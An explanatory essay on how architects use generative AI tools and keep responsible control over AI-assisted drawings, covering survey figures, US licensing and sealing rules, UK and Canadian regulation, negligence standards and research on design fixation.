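# Keeping architects in control of generative AI design tools

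## What generative tools do in an architect's office

Generative design tools are programs that produce images, text, plans or building models from a prompt, a sketch or a set of constraints. Many architects began using them after 2022, when image generators such as Midjourney began turning a typed sentence into a convincing picture of a building. Offices now also use them to lay out floors, write specifications, look up building codes and edit digital models. Licensing laws and professional codes still hold a person responsible for the design. Whether that person can control a design when software has produced much of it depends a good deal on the kind of software and when in the project it was used.

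### From brief to building

Suppose a town council wants a small public library. The project stages below follow the Plan of Work of the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), the usual framework in the UK. American offices do roughly the same work in phases called schematic design, design development and construction documents.

The project starts with the brief, in which the council sets out what it needs: a reading room for sixty, a children's corner and a meeting room, along with the budget and the site. The architect helps write the brief and checks whether the site can hold everything in it, but the council decides what goes in it. At concept design, the architect proposes where the entrance goes, how tall the building stands and which way the reading room faces, and the council accepts the proposal or sends it back. Few dimensions are firm at this stage, but these choices constrain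 most of what follows.

During developed design, which RIBA calls spatial coordination, engineers add columns and ducts to the design. The structural engineer decides how thick a beam must be, and the architect decides what to do if it overlaps a window. In England the client usually applies for planning permission around the end of this stage, and the local planning authority decides whether the building may be built there.

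Technical design turns the agreed scheme into drawings that a builder can price and follow, and a specification that sets out products, standards and workmanship. A building control body in the UK, or a local building department in the US, then decides whether the documents satisfy the code. US departments commonly require an architect's seal, a stamp or signature that makes the architect answerable for the contents. During construction, the contractor decides how and in what order to build. If the architect's appointment covers this stage, the architect answers queries, inspects the work and accepts or refuses substitute products.

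### Where the tools come in

Architects use image generators at the concept stage. The most common kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided at each step by the prompt, until a picture remains. It can also take a sketch, keep its outline and add brick, trees and evening light. The result is a grid of coloured pixels, so an image of the library might show a timber reading room without specifying how long the room is, what holds up the roof or what lies behind the viewer.

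Architects commonly use generative tools to make images. Dezeen's *Big-name studios encouraging architects to use AI* collected answers from 26 leading practices (another 27 declined or did not reply). All but one used AI, and 16 of those 25 used it to make images. The Danish firm CF Møller estimated that its use of the image editor Photoshop had fallen by 80% as a result.

Floor-plan and massing generators are used at about the same stage but work on geometry. Massing is the overall volume of a building, before anyone has drawn rooms or windows. The user supplies a site boundary, a height limit and perhaps a list of rooms with their areas, and the program returns candidate arrangements, often dozens of them. Some programs learned from existing plans, others search for layouts that obey stated rules, and a product may do both. Some return a picture of a plan without measurements, while others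 return room outlines with coordinates that an architect can import into a modelling program.

Architects use language models at every stage, because every stage produces text. These models write a fragment at a time, choosing each based on how likely it is to follow the text so far. An architect might ask one how wide the library's escape door must be, or have it draft the clause for an acoustic ceiling. Architects do much of this work with general-purpose models. In Dezeen's survey, 44% of the studios used Anthropic's Claude, and smaller shares used Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. There are also specialist products, such as the assistant for building-code research sold by UpCodes, which published *The State of AI in AEC* (2026). Such an assistant can retrieve passages of the code and compose its answer from them, which gives the architect something to check the answer against. Without those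 passages, and sometimes even with them, the model may hallucinate, or present something false or invented as fact. May Winfield, a construction lawyer writing in RIBA (2025), gives the example of someone who asks whether a design is buildable and safe and is wrongly told that it is.

The newest tools are agents, which are language models with permission to act. Given an instruction such as "renumber the first-floor doors and update the schedule", an agent reads the building model, sends commands to the modelling software, checks the result and repeats. Shane Burger, chief design technology officer at the American firm SOM, told Dezeen that agent-based workflows there handle documentation, data cleanup and the review of long documents. Such work falls mostly in the developed and technical design stages, and its errors are harder to see than an image generator's. Anyone looking at a picture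 can notice a staircase that leads nowhere, but a wrong value in one property of one door is easy to miss, and by then fewer people are left to check the work.

### The older generative design

Long before generative AI, architects used "generative design" for a different method, in which the architect writes the rules, often in Grasshopper, a visual scripting tool that runs inside the modelling program Rhinoceros. For example, if the library's shelves are 0.6 metres deep with a 1.2-metre aisle after each row, a room 12 metres long fits six rows, the whole part of 12 ÷ 1.8. Widening the aisles to 1.5 metres reduces that to five, the whole part of 12 ÷ 2.1. If the librarian asks why there is one row fewer, the architect can point to the aisle width. More ambitious versions vary many dimensions at once and keep the layouts that score best on a measure the architect chose, such as daylight.

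When a generator has learned from examples, the architect can't point to anything in it that explains a layout. It computes the layout from a very large set of numerical weights, adjusted during training, and usually a random starting point, so the same request can return a different plan the next time. The architect can learn a lot by changing the prompt and comparing the results, but this doesn't show why the generator produced a particular plan.

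The distinction between the two is not always clear. A search across forty variables can produce a form that its own author struggles to explain, even though every step can be retraced. A language model can now write the Grasshopper script itself, leaving the office with rules that anyone can read but nobody there chose. Surveys also blur the distinction. RIBA's 2025 questionnaire listed generative design, parametric design and model generation as separate activities in which a practice might use AI, and a respondent could have ticked "generative design" with either meaning in mind.

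### One wall, one door and the opening between them

An agent usually edits a building information model, or BIM. A BIM represents a wall as an object of the type "wall", with a length, a height, a material and links to other objects, whereas an ordinary drawing shows it as two parallel lines. Revit and Archicad are widely used programs for making BIMs, and programs like these exchange models in an open file format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC).

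The wall between the library's reading room and its staircase is 6 metres long, 3 metres high and 0.2 metres thick, and it has a door in it. An IFC file describes the wall, the opening and the door as three separate objects, linked by two relations. IfcRelVoidsElement records that the opening makes a void in the wall, and IfcRelFillsElement records that the door fills the opening.

Keeping the wall, opening and door as separate objects matters when the design changes. The solid wall has a volume of 3.6 cubic metres. An opening 1 metre wide and 2.1 metres high removes 0.42, leaving 3.18 cubic metres of material to buy. If someone deletes only the door, the hole remains. If a program inserts a door without an opening, the door is embedded in solid wall. A rendering from the corridor may look normal, but the calculated wall volume will still be 3.6 cubic metres. In a well-made file, the opening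 is positioned relative to the wall and the door relative to the opening, so moving the wall moves both. An image generator can draw a door in a wall, but the picture contains no linked objects to move or measure.

The objects also have properties. A door has a field for its fire rating, the number of minutes it should hold back a fire. The format doesn't require anyone to fill in this field, and a technically valid IFC file can describe an illegal building.

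Real building models are less consistent than textbook examples. In 2025, RIBA asked practices whether they kept their models in line with ISO 19650, the international standard for managing BIM information, including how a team names, shares and approves its files. Only 16% always did, and 38% never did. Small practices were the least likely to do so. That may be sensible for a house extension, but it leaves many offices with little of the orderly building data that a tool might rely on.

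### How many offices use them

RIBA's *‘No turning back’* (2024) reported that 41% of respondents used AI on at least the occasional project. The figure is usually dated 2024, but members answered the survey in October and November 2023. The share rose to 59% in RIBA's 2025 survey and 74% in its 2026 survey.

Accounts of the latest survey differ on how often the 74% use AI. RIBA said in its press text, which the Construction Industry Council reproduced as CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), that they use it "for most projects". The construction lawyers Croft and Benz (2026) wrote in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* that they use it "at least occasionally". RIBA's own breakdown of the 59% for 2025 shows that 5% of practices used AI on every project, 9% on most, 21% on some and 24% on the occasional one. Only 14% therefore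 used it on most or all projects. Since the 74% continues the same series, it almost certainly includes occasional users too, and the press wording makes AI use sound far more routine than the survey found.

| Practices using AI on at least the occasional project | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59% | 74% |
| Large (50 or more staff) | 83% | over 90% |
| Medium | 64% | 84% |
| Small | 48% | 63% |

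The respondents to these surveys were volunteers. Just under 500 people answered in 2025, and RIBA calls the results a good indication but not definitive. CIAT's *RIBA AI Survey 2026* (2026), a notice from the professional body for architectural technologists, shared the link to the 2026 survey, so some respondents may not be architects. People with strong feelings about AI also have more reason to respond. This self-selection makes the individual figures less reliable, but it affects the trend less if similar people volunteered each time.

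Croft and Benz report that among the 2026 respondents who use AI, 56% use it for early visualisation, 40% for checking compliance with standards and regulations, and 24% for specifications or technical design. Multiplying by the 74% of practices that use AI gives very roughly 41%, 30% and 18% of all practices. The year before, RIBA put visualisation at 70% of users and specification writing at 58%, but those figures included practices that did the task "rarely". Overall use rose by fifteen points over the same year, so the lower 2026 figures, especially for specifications, more likely reflect a change in the question than a real decline.

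Croft and Benz report that 73% of AI users say their productivity has improved, while the press text gives 75%. More importantly, 17% agree that their designs are better because of AI. The press text wrongly describes this share as "fewer than one in six", so Croft and Benz's productivity figure seems slightly more reliable, though the two-point difference matters little. Part of the gap between 17% and 73% arises because an office that uses a language model to write reports has no reason to credit it with better buildings. But AI users in RIBA's 2025 survey also doubted the benefits when asked narrower questions. Half disagreed that AI had made their specifications more accurate, while 16% agreed. For modelling and simulation, 51% disagreed and 11% agreed. These figures reflect architects' opinions of their own work, and no one inspected the specifications.

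American figures are either older or cover engineers as well as architects. *The Architect’s Journey to Specification* (2025), from the American Institute of Architects (AIA), found that 6% of respondents used AI regularly and another 53% were experimenting, while 8% of firm leaders had integrated it into their practices, according to AIA's summary of the research. The software company Deltek, which surveys architecture and engineering firms together, found 53% using AI in the study that BD+C's *AI adoption surging across AE industry* (2025) describes, up from 38% a year earlier. In the next edition, which ForConstructionPros' *Deltek Report Finds Labor and AI Challenges Reshaping A&E Industry* covers, the figure was 70%, and 38% of firms reported measurable business benefits. Deltek sells software to these firms, and engineers may use AI very differently from architects, but the rise is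 similar to the British one.

### Final authority and effective control

None of these surveys measures whether architects can still find the mistakes. In 2025, 95% of RIBA's respondents rejected the idea that AI is an adequate substitute for professional judgement. This shows who they think should make decisions, but it doesn't measure how well they can make them.

Final authority is the recognised right and duty to accept, change or reject a design before it goes out. Effective control is the practical ability to understand the design, find its faults and change it. Suppose the library's staircase wall has to hold back a fire for an hour, so its door needs a suitable fire rating. An agent, told to standardise forty doors, swaps this one for a type whose fire rating is blank. The architect looks through the drawings, sees forty consistent doors and approves the set. The architect had final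 authority throughout, but effective control would have required a record of which doors had changed, the knowledge that this wall needed a fire-rated door, and a model in which someone could put the right door back.

A person can also have control without authority. An architectural assistant who drew a staircase may know every door on it but have no right to issue the drawing. Architects have always signed work that other people drew, so control and authority were separated long before AI. AI has increased the volume of such work and made it harder to find out the reasons behind it. A principal could ask the assistant why a door was there and get an answer from someone who had thought about it. A language model will also produce an explanation on request, but this is more generated text and may have little to do with how the door got there.

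Software can narrow the gap too. A query that lists every unrated door in a fire-resisting wall takes seconds, and it may catch what a tired person misses at the end of a long set of drawings. David Gianotten, managing partner of the Dutch firm OMA, told Dezeen that the practice wants AI to take over "administrative and verification tasks" so that architects can spend more time on observation and critical thinking. This is reasonable for door numbers. It is riskier for checks that teach an architect about the building, because an architect who skips them loses some of the knowledge needed to overrule the software. American licensing rules already require knowledge as well as authority, under a test called responsible control.

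## What an architect answers for when signing AI-assisted work

Each US state licenses its own architects and decides what they may seal. Many states borrow from a model law published by the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), the association of the licensing boards. O'Beirne (2024), in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, quotes the model law's January 2024 wording and knows of no state that has adopted it in full.

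Under the model law, an architect in responsible control must have "the ultimate authority" over the design and technical decisions behind a project's documents, and "the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" those decisions. The first requirement is final authority, and the second comes close to effective control. A principal who can reject any drawing but can't say what is in it meets only the first.

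Under a separate clause, an architect who seals a document asserts that they had responsible control over its content "during its preparation" and that they applied the standard of care, meaning the skill and diligence that a reasonably competent architect would show in the same circumstances. A footnote adds that the architect "is familiar with all aspects of the document preparation". The seal therefore partly attests to how the document was prepared, and it is false if the architect had nothing to do with a drawing until it was finished, even if the drawing has no errors.

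An earlier wording, which several states still use, includes the timing in the definition itself. NCARB's *Rules of Conduct*, as Wyoming adopted them, define responsible control as control over technical submissions, and "detailed professional knowledge" of them, "during their preparation". Architects must exercise as much of both as architects ordinarily do when they apply the standard of care. Iowa Administrative Code's *Rules of conduct* (2025) has nearly the same definition. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 5535.1* keeps "during their preparation" but leaves out the knowledge requirement.

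The timing matters because the finished drawing doesn't show many of the design decisions behind it. Suppose the library's staircase could have gone on the north side, where it would have served the meeting room too. Someone who was there when the team chose the south side knows what they gave up and why, but someone who sees just the final plan can tell only that the staircase works.

Rule 4.102 of the American Institute of Architects (AIA) *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2024) also forbids members to sign or seal work "for which they do not have responsible control". The commentary defines responsible control as the knowledge and supervision that the standard of care ordinarily requires, and doesn't mention timing. However, the commentary isn't part of the Code, and the AIA enforces only the rules. It can discipline only its members, and its most severe penalty is ending their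 membership, whereas a state board can revoke an architect's licence.

The commentary allows a member to seal the work of licensed consultants after reviewing it, after coordinating its preparation, or with the intention of being responsible for its adequacy. This covers the library's structural engineer, who is licensed and also responsible for the beams. If a language model sizes the beams instead, the allowance doesn't apply, because no second licensed person is responsible for them.

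### Directing, reviewing and stamping

Three hypothetical architects each seal a set of AI-assisted drawings for the library. They use similar software but get involved at different times.

One of them directs an agent edit by edit. She tells it to put a one-hour fire door in the staircase wall, checks the result in the building model, and undoes it if it's wrong. She can properly seal the work under every wording above, provided she knows enough to judge each change, because she made the decisions and knew the content as it took shape.

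The Alabama Administrative Code's *Professional Conduct* lets an architect seal work that the architect prepared, work by "persons under the architect's responsible control" and, on certain conditions, work by another architect. Software isn't a person, so an AI-drafted sheet qualifies only if the architect counts as having prepared it. That reading is natural when she has specified each door, but it becomes strained when she has typed a paragraph and received sixty sheets. Working "edit by edit" doesn't always settle the question, because a single edit can be as small as "renumber the doors" or as large as "make the first floor comply with the fire code", which hands over dozens of decisions at once.

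Another architect gives an AI system the brief and the site, receives a finished drawing set, and spends a week checking and correcting it. Whether he may seal the drawings is disputed.

The clearest rule against signing work after only reviewing it is in the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *Rules and Regulations* (2025). Reviewing and correcting submissions after people outside the architect's direction have prepared them is not responsible control, because the reviewer had neither control over their content nor detailed knowledge of it "throughout their preparation". Alabama has a similar rule. Virginia's regulation, which O'Beirne presents as a model of clarity, requires critical examination of other people's work "during and after preparation". It also requires the professional to make the decisions that affect public safety, or approve them before anyone implements them, which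 includes considering the alternatives.

Mississippi's ban on after-the-fact review doesn't cover work done by software, because software is not an "individual". But another paragraph of the same rule requires architects to supervise and take part in the preparation of all documents they seal, and to have "full knowledge of their preparation prior to their completion". An architect who first saw the drawings when they were complete can't meet that condition, whether a person or software drew them.

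O'Beirne's best authority is a 1997 Maryland decision, *State Board of Architects v. James Clark*. The state's statute referred to the architect who "prepared or approved" a document. The court reasoned that an architect may stamp a drawing after reviewing and approving it, even without supervising every aspect of it. O'Beirne warns Maryland architects that the decision is old and that they should check the current law. He also thinks New York's rules set a lower standard than Virginia's.

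Another argument concerns speed. The phrase "during their preparation" suits drawings that take weeks and give a supervisor many chances to step in. If software produces the drawings in ten minutes, nobody can supervise the process, and one could say that preparation begins when the architect opens the file. An architect who then asks why the staircase is on the south side, tries it on the north, regenerates two floors and redraws a third may come to know the building as well as one who spent two months directing a junior.

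This argument seems right, but it helps him only to the extent that he stops reviewing and starts designing. If he spends a week looking for mistakes, he learns what the set contains but not what the software could have done instead, and people who check plausible output also miss errors. He fails in Mississippi, almost certainly in Virginia, and probably under the model law's sealing clause. He may pass where a statute accepts approval after review. The size of the job also matters, since an experienced architect can rethink every decision in a garage conversion in an afternoon, but nobody can do that for a hospital.

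The remaining architect stamps the set without reading it, which is improper everywhere. Even the Maryland court allowed a stamp only after review. Mississippi calls the offence "plan stamping" and can penalise it even if nobody was hurt. Its guideline penalty starts at suspension and a $2,500 fine. The guideline for negligence starts lower, at a reprimand, a year's probation and the same fine. The maximum for any violation is revocation and a $5,000 fine.

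Architects could seal work with little review even before AI arrived. O'Beirne recalls one who claimed to be in responsible control of all his firm's projects and sealed work for five to ten of them a week. Even if he did nothing else in a forty-hour week, he had only four to eight hours for each project. O'Beirne points out that time sheets could become evidence before a licensing board. Generative tools will let more offices work at that pace, and their time sheets will also record how little time the architect spent on each project.

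### What regulators have done since 2024

NCARB adopted a position on AI in 2024, after 150 licensing board members disagreed at a workshop about how far regulators should get involved. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reproduces the text. NCARB holds that regulators should not limit technology that helps architects protect the public. It considers evaluating particular tools outside its mission and sees no precedent for enforcing limits on a tool's use. It says any regulation of AI must keep the licensed architect in responsible control and accountable for everything under the seal.

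It makes sense not to regulate particular tools, because a list of approved software would be out of date within months, while a rule about control also applies to new tools. Hardly anyone disputes that the architect is accountable, but it is harder to decide how much control is enough. NCARB left that question for later. It planned to reassess whether the "parameters" of responsible control suit AI, and to look at whether, when and how architects should declare their use of AI and the datasets behind it.

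NCARB's published business since then shows little sign of an answer. The papers for the California Architects Board's February *Board Meeting* (2026) include the three resolutions NCARB drafted for its members' vote in June 2026. They concern an agreement with the UK, a tidying of old policies, and certification for architects who took older exams. In its March bulletin, NCARB (2026) reported on new routes to a licence and the overlap between design professions, but reported no AI rule or guidance. Work may still be going on in committee. NCARB's chief executive, Michael Armstrong, briefed the California board in February with AI on the agenda. The minutes, included in the papers for the California Architects Board's May *Board Meeting* (2026), record no decision about it.

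California is still studying the question. In November 2025, its architects board heard from Brian Soublet about regulating emerging technologies at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, where he was formerly chief counsel. The board's 2025–2028 plan includes amending its regulations where necessary to keep up with current technology.

Mississippi has gone further. Since June 8, 2026, architects there may not delegate "critical decision-making responsibilities" to automated systems, technological tools or AI, according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Rules* (2026). They must also retain professional judgement and responsible control over "all design decisions".

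The rule doesn't define "critical". The fire rating of the library's staircase door is surely critical. The door's number probably isn't, although a fire crew might need it to find the door. "Automated systems" and "technological tools" are also broad enough to cover the older Grasshopper script that searches for the layout with the best daylight, and the engineering software that offices have used for decades, which the board can hardly have meant to ban. The workable reading is that software may calculate and propose, while the architect chooses. But an architect who accepts every proposal has still formally delegated nothing, so a board would need some evidence of what she actually considered.

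Mississippi's rule on outside drafting services suggests what that evidence could look like. Such a service may not do original design work, and the architect must keep proof for at least five years that the design was their own. The board's list of suitable records includes sketches from different stages, calculations, meeting notes, and notes of reviews and corrections. The board wrote the rule for drafting firms, and it is unclear whether the board would treat an AI subscription as one. If it did, an architect could not use a generated floor plan at all. Either way, an architect with these records is in a far better position than one with only the finished file.

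Iowa's sealing rule is worded generally. Architects may seal work only if they have "direct professional knowledge and direct supervisory control" of it, with an allowance for licensed consultants (Iowa Administrative Code, 2026).

Engineering boards have been more specific. In its AI guidelines, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) calls for full professional knowledge and control of the work, including "the data inputs to any AI model". No engineer can know everything that went into training a commercial language model, so this must mean the data the engineer supplies. The board also calls for records of inputs and outputs, and for an engineer who can answer questions about the decisions in the work. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent licensees a national position statement on AI. In its covering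 letter, included in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the board notes that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

None of this binds architects, but the North Carolina test of being able to answer questions would work well for them. A board member could point at the staircase door and ask why it is there. An architect who has to ask the language model doesn't have detailed knowledge of the drawing.

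Disciplinary cases would show how boards apply these rules to AI, but the public can see little of them. The New York State Board for Architecture reviewed three disciplinary cases in a closed session in February 2026, according to the papers for its May *Board Meeting* (2026), and the minutes give no details. California's board also deliberates on discipline in private. Even a published order might not mention AI, because the offence is sealing work that one did not control, whether a drafter or a program produced it. Lawsuits over building defects often end in a settlement, which leaves no ruling. The absence of a well-known AI case would therefore be weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

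Boards do talk openly about seal fraud, in which someone uses an architect's seal without permission. It came up at NCARB's March 2026 meetings, where an enforcement panel mentioned a recent $30,000 fine. Oklahoma no longer includes licence numbers in its online search results. Forgery is a different problem from careless sealing, because the architect named on the drawing may never have heard of the project.

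### The UK and Canada

In the UK, under the Architects Act 1997, only people on the register of the Architects Registration Board (ARB) may practise under the title "architect", but anyone may design a building and apply for permission to build it. UK architects have no seal, so there is no sealing rule. Someone struck off by the ARB must stop using the title but can go on designing, whereas an American who loses a licence loses the right to do the work.

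The ARB and NCARB nonetheless have an agreement to recognise each other's architects, and one of the 2026 resolutions would make it easier to use. An architect registered in both countries could therefore risk their Mississippi licence by spending a week reviewing a finished AI drawing set, even though doing the same in Manchester would break no comparable rule.

British architects still answer for their work when they use AI. The ARB's current Code of Conduct, in force since September 2025, sets standards of competence and professional practice. An architect who issued an AI-generated plan after a grossly inadequate review could face a charge of serious professional incompetence. The charge would concern the quality of the architect's work, so the ARB would not need to establish when the architect took control of the drawing.

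In England, the building regulations add duties for designers, whether or not they are architects. Since October 2023, anyone who designs in the course of a business has needed the skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours for the job. Designers must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the building, if built as drawn, would comply with the regulations. A project with more than one contractor also needs a principal designer, who plans, manages and monitors the design work. Only a person or a company can hold these duties, so nobody can pass them to software.

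The English duty concerns the result, so in one respect it suits AI better than the American test, which concerns the process. It doesn't depend on how long a drawing took or whether software counts as an "individual". But "reasonable steps" is vague until something goes wrong and a court has to decide what would have been reasonable, whereas an American board can act on a false seal before construction starts.

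In RIBA's research on AI, 55% of respondents expected the technology to let people without professional qualifications design buildings. UK law already allows this, but AI makes their drawings look better, and perhaps makes them better. Planning officers and builders used to be able to recognise a homeowner's sketch and treat it accordingly. The same homeowner can now produce a tidy set of plans with a dimension on every wall.

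RIBA is campaigning for the law to reserve certain functions to architects. This would make a qualified, identifiable person responsible for the drawings and give some protection to clients who can't tell whether a plausible plan is sound. But architectural technologists and surveyors already design many buildings competently, and reserving functions would leave clients with fewer people to choose from. Such laws also tend to have exemptions. California's law exempts some buildings, including certain single-family houses, and a homeowner using an AI plan generator is most likely to be designing a house.

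Reserving a function to architects would also secure only their final authority. The American boards have had reserved functions for generations and still need a penalty for plan stamping. If Parliament required an architect's signature on every set of plans, some architects would sell signatures, and AI would produce plenty of tidy drawings for them to sign. A reservation would therefore need something like the American control test, which would bring the same difficulties over the phrase "during their preparation".

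In Canada, provincial and territorial bodies license architects, and the Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC) represents them. In a statement of April 28, 2026, RAIC (2026) said that AI does not replace the architect's duty of care, judgement or accountability, and that architects must review and verify AI output before relying on it. RAIC went further than NCARB on disclosure, saying that architects should be transparent where AI "meaningfully contributes to professional outputs". It may be unclear whether this covers a specification clause that AI has only tidied up. RAIC has promised guidance on disclosure and other matters, but the statement includes no test of how much control an architect needs.

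### Fault for using AI, and fault for not using it

A client who loses money on a defective design usually sues for negligence or breach of contract, and the case then depends on whether the architect met the standard of care. The Mississippi Administrative Code's *Competence* rule uses the traditional wording, the knowledge and skill "ordinarily applied by architects of good standing, practicing in the same locality". The AIA's Rule 1.101 is almost the same but requires a "consistent pattern" of care, so an isolated minor lapse is not an ethics offence. A single lapse that causes a loss can still be enough for a negligence claim. The AIA also states that its Code doesn't define the standard of care and should not be used in a civil action as evidence that an architect breached that standard.

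Careless use of AI fits the traditional formula fairly easily. Suppose the architect asks a language model how wide the library's escape door must be, and it gives a width that is too small and cites a clause that doesn't exist. The architect copies the figure into the drawings, the builder follows them, and the council pays to widen the opening. A court would ask whether a competent architect would have checked the code. The AIA's Code lets members rely on "other qualified persons" for the meaning of regulations, but a language model isn't a person. Showing that most architects now ask a chatbot such questions wouldn't help the architect if most of them also check the answer.

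It is harder to fault an architect for not using AI, because the standard depends on what other architects do. If most offices come to run an automatic query for unrated fire doors, an office that checks by eye and misses one will struggle to defend itself. Going by RIBA's 2026 figures, though, most British practices don't yet use AI for compliance checks. American courts may also consider the locality, so the standard could change sooner in New York than in rural Mississippi.

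Courts sometimes require a precaution before most of a trade has adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may lag in adopting a useful device. The radios were cheap, they worked, and they could prevent a large loss.

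Courts usually defer more to professionals than to tug owners, judging them mainly by the practice of their own profession. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. English courts start from the *Bolam* test, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that practice must also withstand logical analysis.

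People knew how well the radio and the glaucoma test worked, which is often not true of AI tools. A query for doors with a blank fire rating is comparable to the radio because it is cheap, quick and accurate about what the building model contains. It also doesn't need generative AI, but a court would care more about the missing check than the type of software. Asking a language model whether a whole building is safe is very different, because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the version of the language model. Liability for failing to use software will probably come first for narrow checks like the door query, and much later, if at all, for general advice.

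The same architect can also be at fault in both ways. Suppose the library's architect runs an AI checker and gets 200 warnings, of which 190 are trivial. She dismisses all of them, including the correct one about the staircase door. Without the checker, she might have argued that the mistake was easy to miss, but now a dated file shows that she was warned. Some architects may conclude that it's safer not to run the checker, and a lawyer might agree for now, but that advice gets worse as more of their competitors run it.

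Responsible control depends on ordinary practice too. The earlier NCARB wording and California's both require the amount of control that architects "ordinarily" exercise when they apply the standard of care. If most architects came to review finished AI drawing sets and seal them, defence lawyers would argue that this is now the ordinary amount. The requirement could then weaken even if no legislature changed its wording. The phrase "during their preparation" would still impose some limit, but architects who had stopped taking part in preparation would be tempted to read it loosely. The risk is smaller in Mississippi and Virginia, because their rules list what the architect must do.

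## Starting a design without letting the first generated image decide it

At the concept stage, architects can move the library's entrance by drawing one new sketch, but after seeing a convincing generated image, they can settle on where the entrance goes before anyone has discussed it. Researchers had studied a version of this problem, called design fixation, for thirty years before Midjourney existed. Designers show it when they keep features of an example they have seen, even after being told those features are faulty.

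### A coffee cup with known flaws

The term comes from David Jansson and Steven Smith of Texas A&M University. Song's *Fixation by Design* describes their 1991 study, in which they showed engineering students a design for a spill-proof coffee cup, pointed out its flaws and asked for new designs. The students kept repeating the flaws in their sketches, even though they knew about them.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) summarizes four experiments in which Jansson and Smith compared people who saw an example design with people who saw only the problem. Both groups drew about the same number of designs, but those who saw the example drew designs that looked more like it. An architect therefore can't rule out fixation by counting sketches, because twenty drawings of the library may all have the same glazed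 gable.

Since the warning about the cup failed, a memo telling staff not to get attached to AI images will probably fail too. Neroni and Crilly later found that showing people their own fixation was more effective than warning them of the general risk. An office could do that in half an hour by running the coffee cup exercise with its own staff.

Repetition isn't always a mistake, though. Some designers copy without noticing, some put other ideas aside for the moment, and some firms deliberately stay with what they do well. An office known for brick courtyards may have good reasons to propose another. The architect loses control when a feature gets into the design without anyone choosing it.

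### Why a finished image may be harder to abandon

A sketch of the library might show where the door goes and leave the rest open. A rendering of the same idea also shows a roof, a type of brick and a window spacing, and the architect may not have chosen any of them. Earlier experiments found that complete, detailed examples tend to cause more fixation. In 2014, Cheng and colleagues found that designers fixated less when they saw only part of a photograph. Effort may matter too, because people find it harder to leave a direction after putting work into it, such as an hour of rewording prompts.

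Song, who teaches at Harvard's Graduate School of Design, also objects to prompting itself. Designers often find out what the problem is by trying to solve it, but a prompt box makes them state the requirements first and returns a finished picture in one click. They also know things about proportion, scale and materials that they can't easily put into words, so a written prompt leaves out much of their skill. Song has watched students arrive with an unresolved but promising spatial idea and generate an image. Forty minutes later they are refining a Midjourney render, and have often forgotten the best part of the idea. The students described this as letting the tool steer.

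The point about words applies less to a tool that accepts a sketch, although the result still looks finished. Students on Song's course tried a different approach, a markerboard that turns freehand drawing into the landform of a plaza as they draw.

Song's account is a teacher's observation, with no comparison group. Architects also pinned up photographs of finished buildings long before AI, and a photograph is at least as realistic as a rendering. To isolate the generator's effect, a study would have to compare using it with both looking through existing pictures and starting from a blank page.

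### Midjourney, Google Images and a blank page

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues made that comparison in May 2023. They recruited 60 students with some visual design experience, few of whom had worked professionally. Each student saw an example robot, in which the researchers had identified 14 features, and then had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as possible for a kind and caring chatbot. Twenty students worked unaided, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney version 4. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch. The fixation score is that number divided by 14.

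Converted into percentages, the researchers' model estimates are about 24% of the features (3.3 out of 14) in a typical unaided sketch, 33% (4.6) with Google Images and 35% (4.9) with Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney increased fixation is strong, with a Bayes factor of 124, where anything above 100 counts as extreme support. But the gap between Midjourney and Google Images is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that looking at pictures increases fixation than that AI has an additional effect.

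The paper also reports that Midjourney users had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people working unaided, but these results are weaker. The range of plausible effects includes zero for both the number and the variety of ideas, and the estimates for Google Images were worse than those for Midjourney. Midjourney users made 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly a third. Originality fell by about three percentage points, which the researchers call negligible. Midjourney was slow in 2023, so some participants lost drawing time waiting for it.

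The prompts help to explain the copying. Participants wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words. Of these, 44% contained a word from the written brief, and more than half mentioned a robot or a chatbot. Of the 468 images Midjourney returned, 44% showed humanoid robots much like the example. Sketches also tended to share more features with the example when the images just before them shared more features with it (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, since someone already thinking about robots would both ask for them and draw them.

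One participant avoided robots by typing "goddess", then drew three similar women's faces that closely followed Midjourney's pictures. The researchers call this fixation displacement, in which a person moves away from the original example but copies the generator instead. The fixation score doesn't measure this because a woman's face shares few features with a robot. Another participant started with "dragon", went through eight sets of images, abandoned a robot based on Einstein and ended with an abstract design unlike anything in the example. People can use a generator to explore, but few participants did so in this study.

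These figures come from people who were mostly new to such tools and used an old version of Midjourney. Newer generators follow long prompts better, which may help architects ask for something specific, but they also produce more polished pictures. The effect could be larger or smaller today.

### Sameness in the generator

Some of the repetition may come from the software. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney. The researchers compared the 96 chairs submitted with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design contest, using an image-recognition model to measure how much the pictures in each set differed from one another. The generated chairs varied less, by about 15% in shape, 17% in colour and 2% in texture.

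Midjourney often produced an ordinary chair with a new surface, such as coloured blocks in the style of Mondrian. When one designer asked ChatGPT for a chair inspired by clouds, meaning something soft, it gave descriptions suited to sleek technology offices, apparently because it associated the word with cloud computing.

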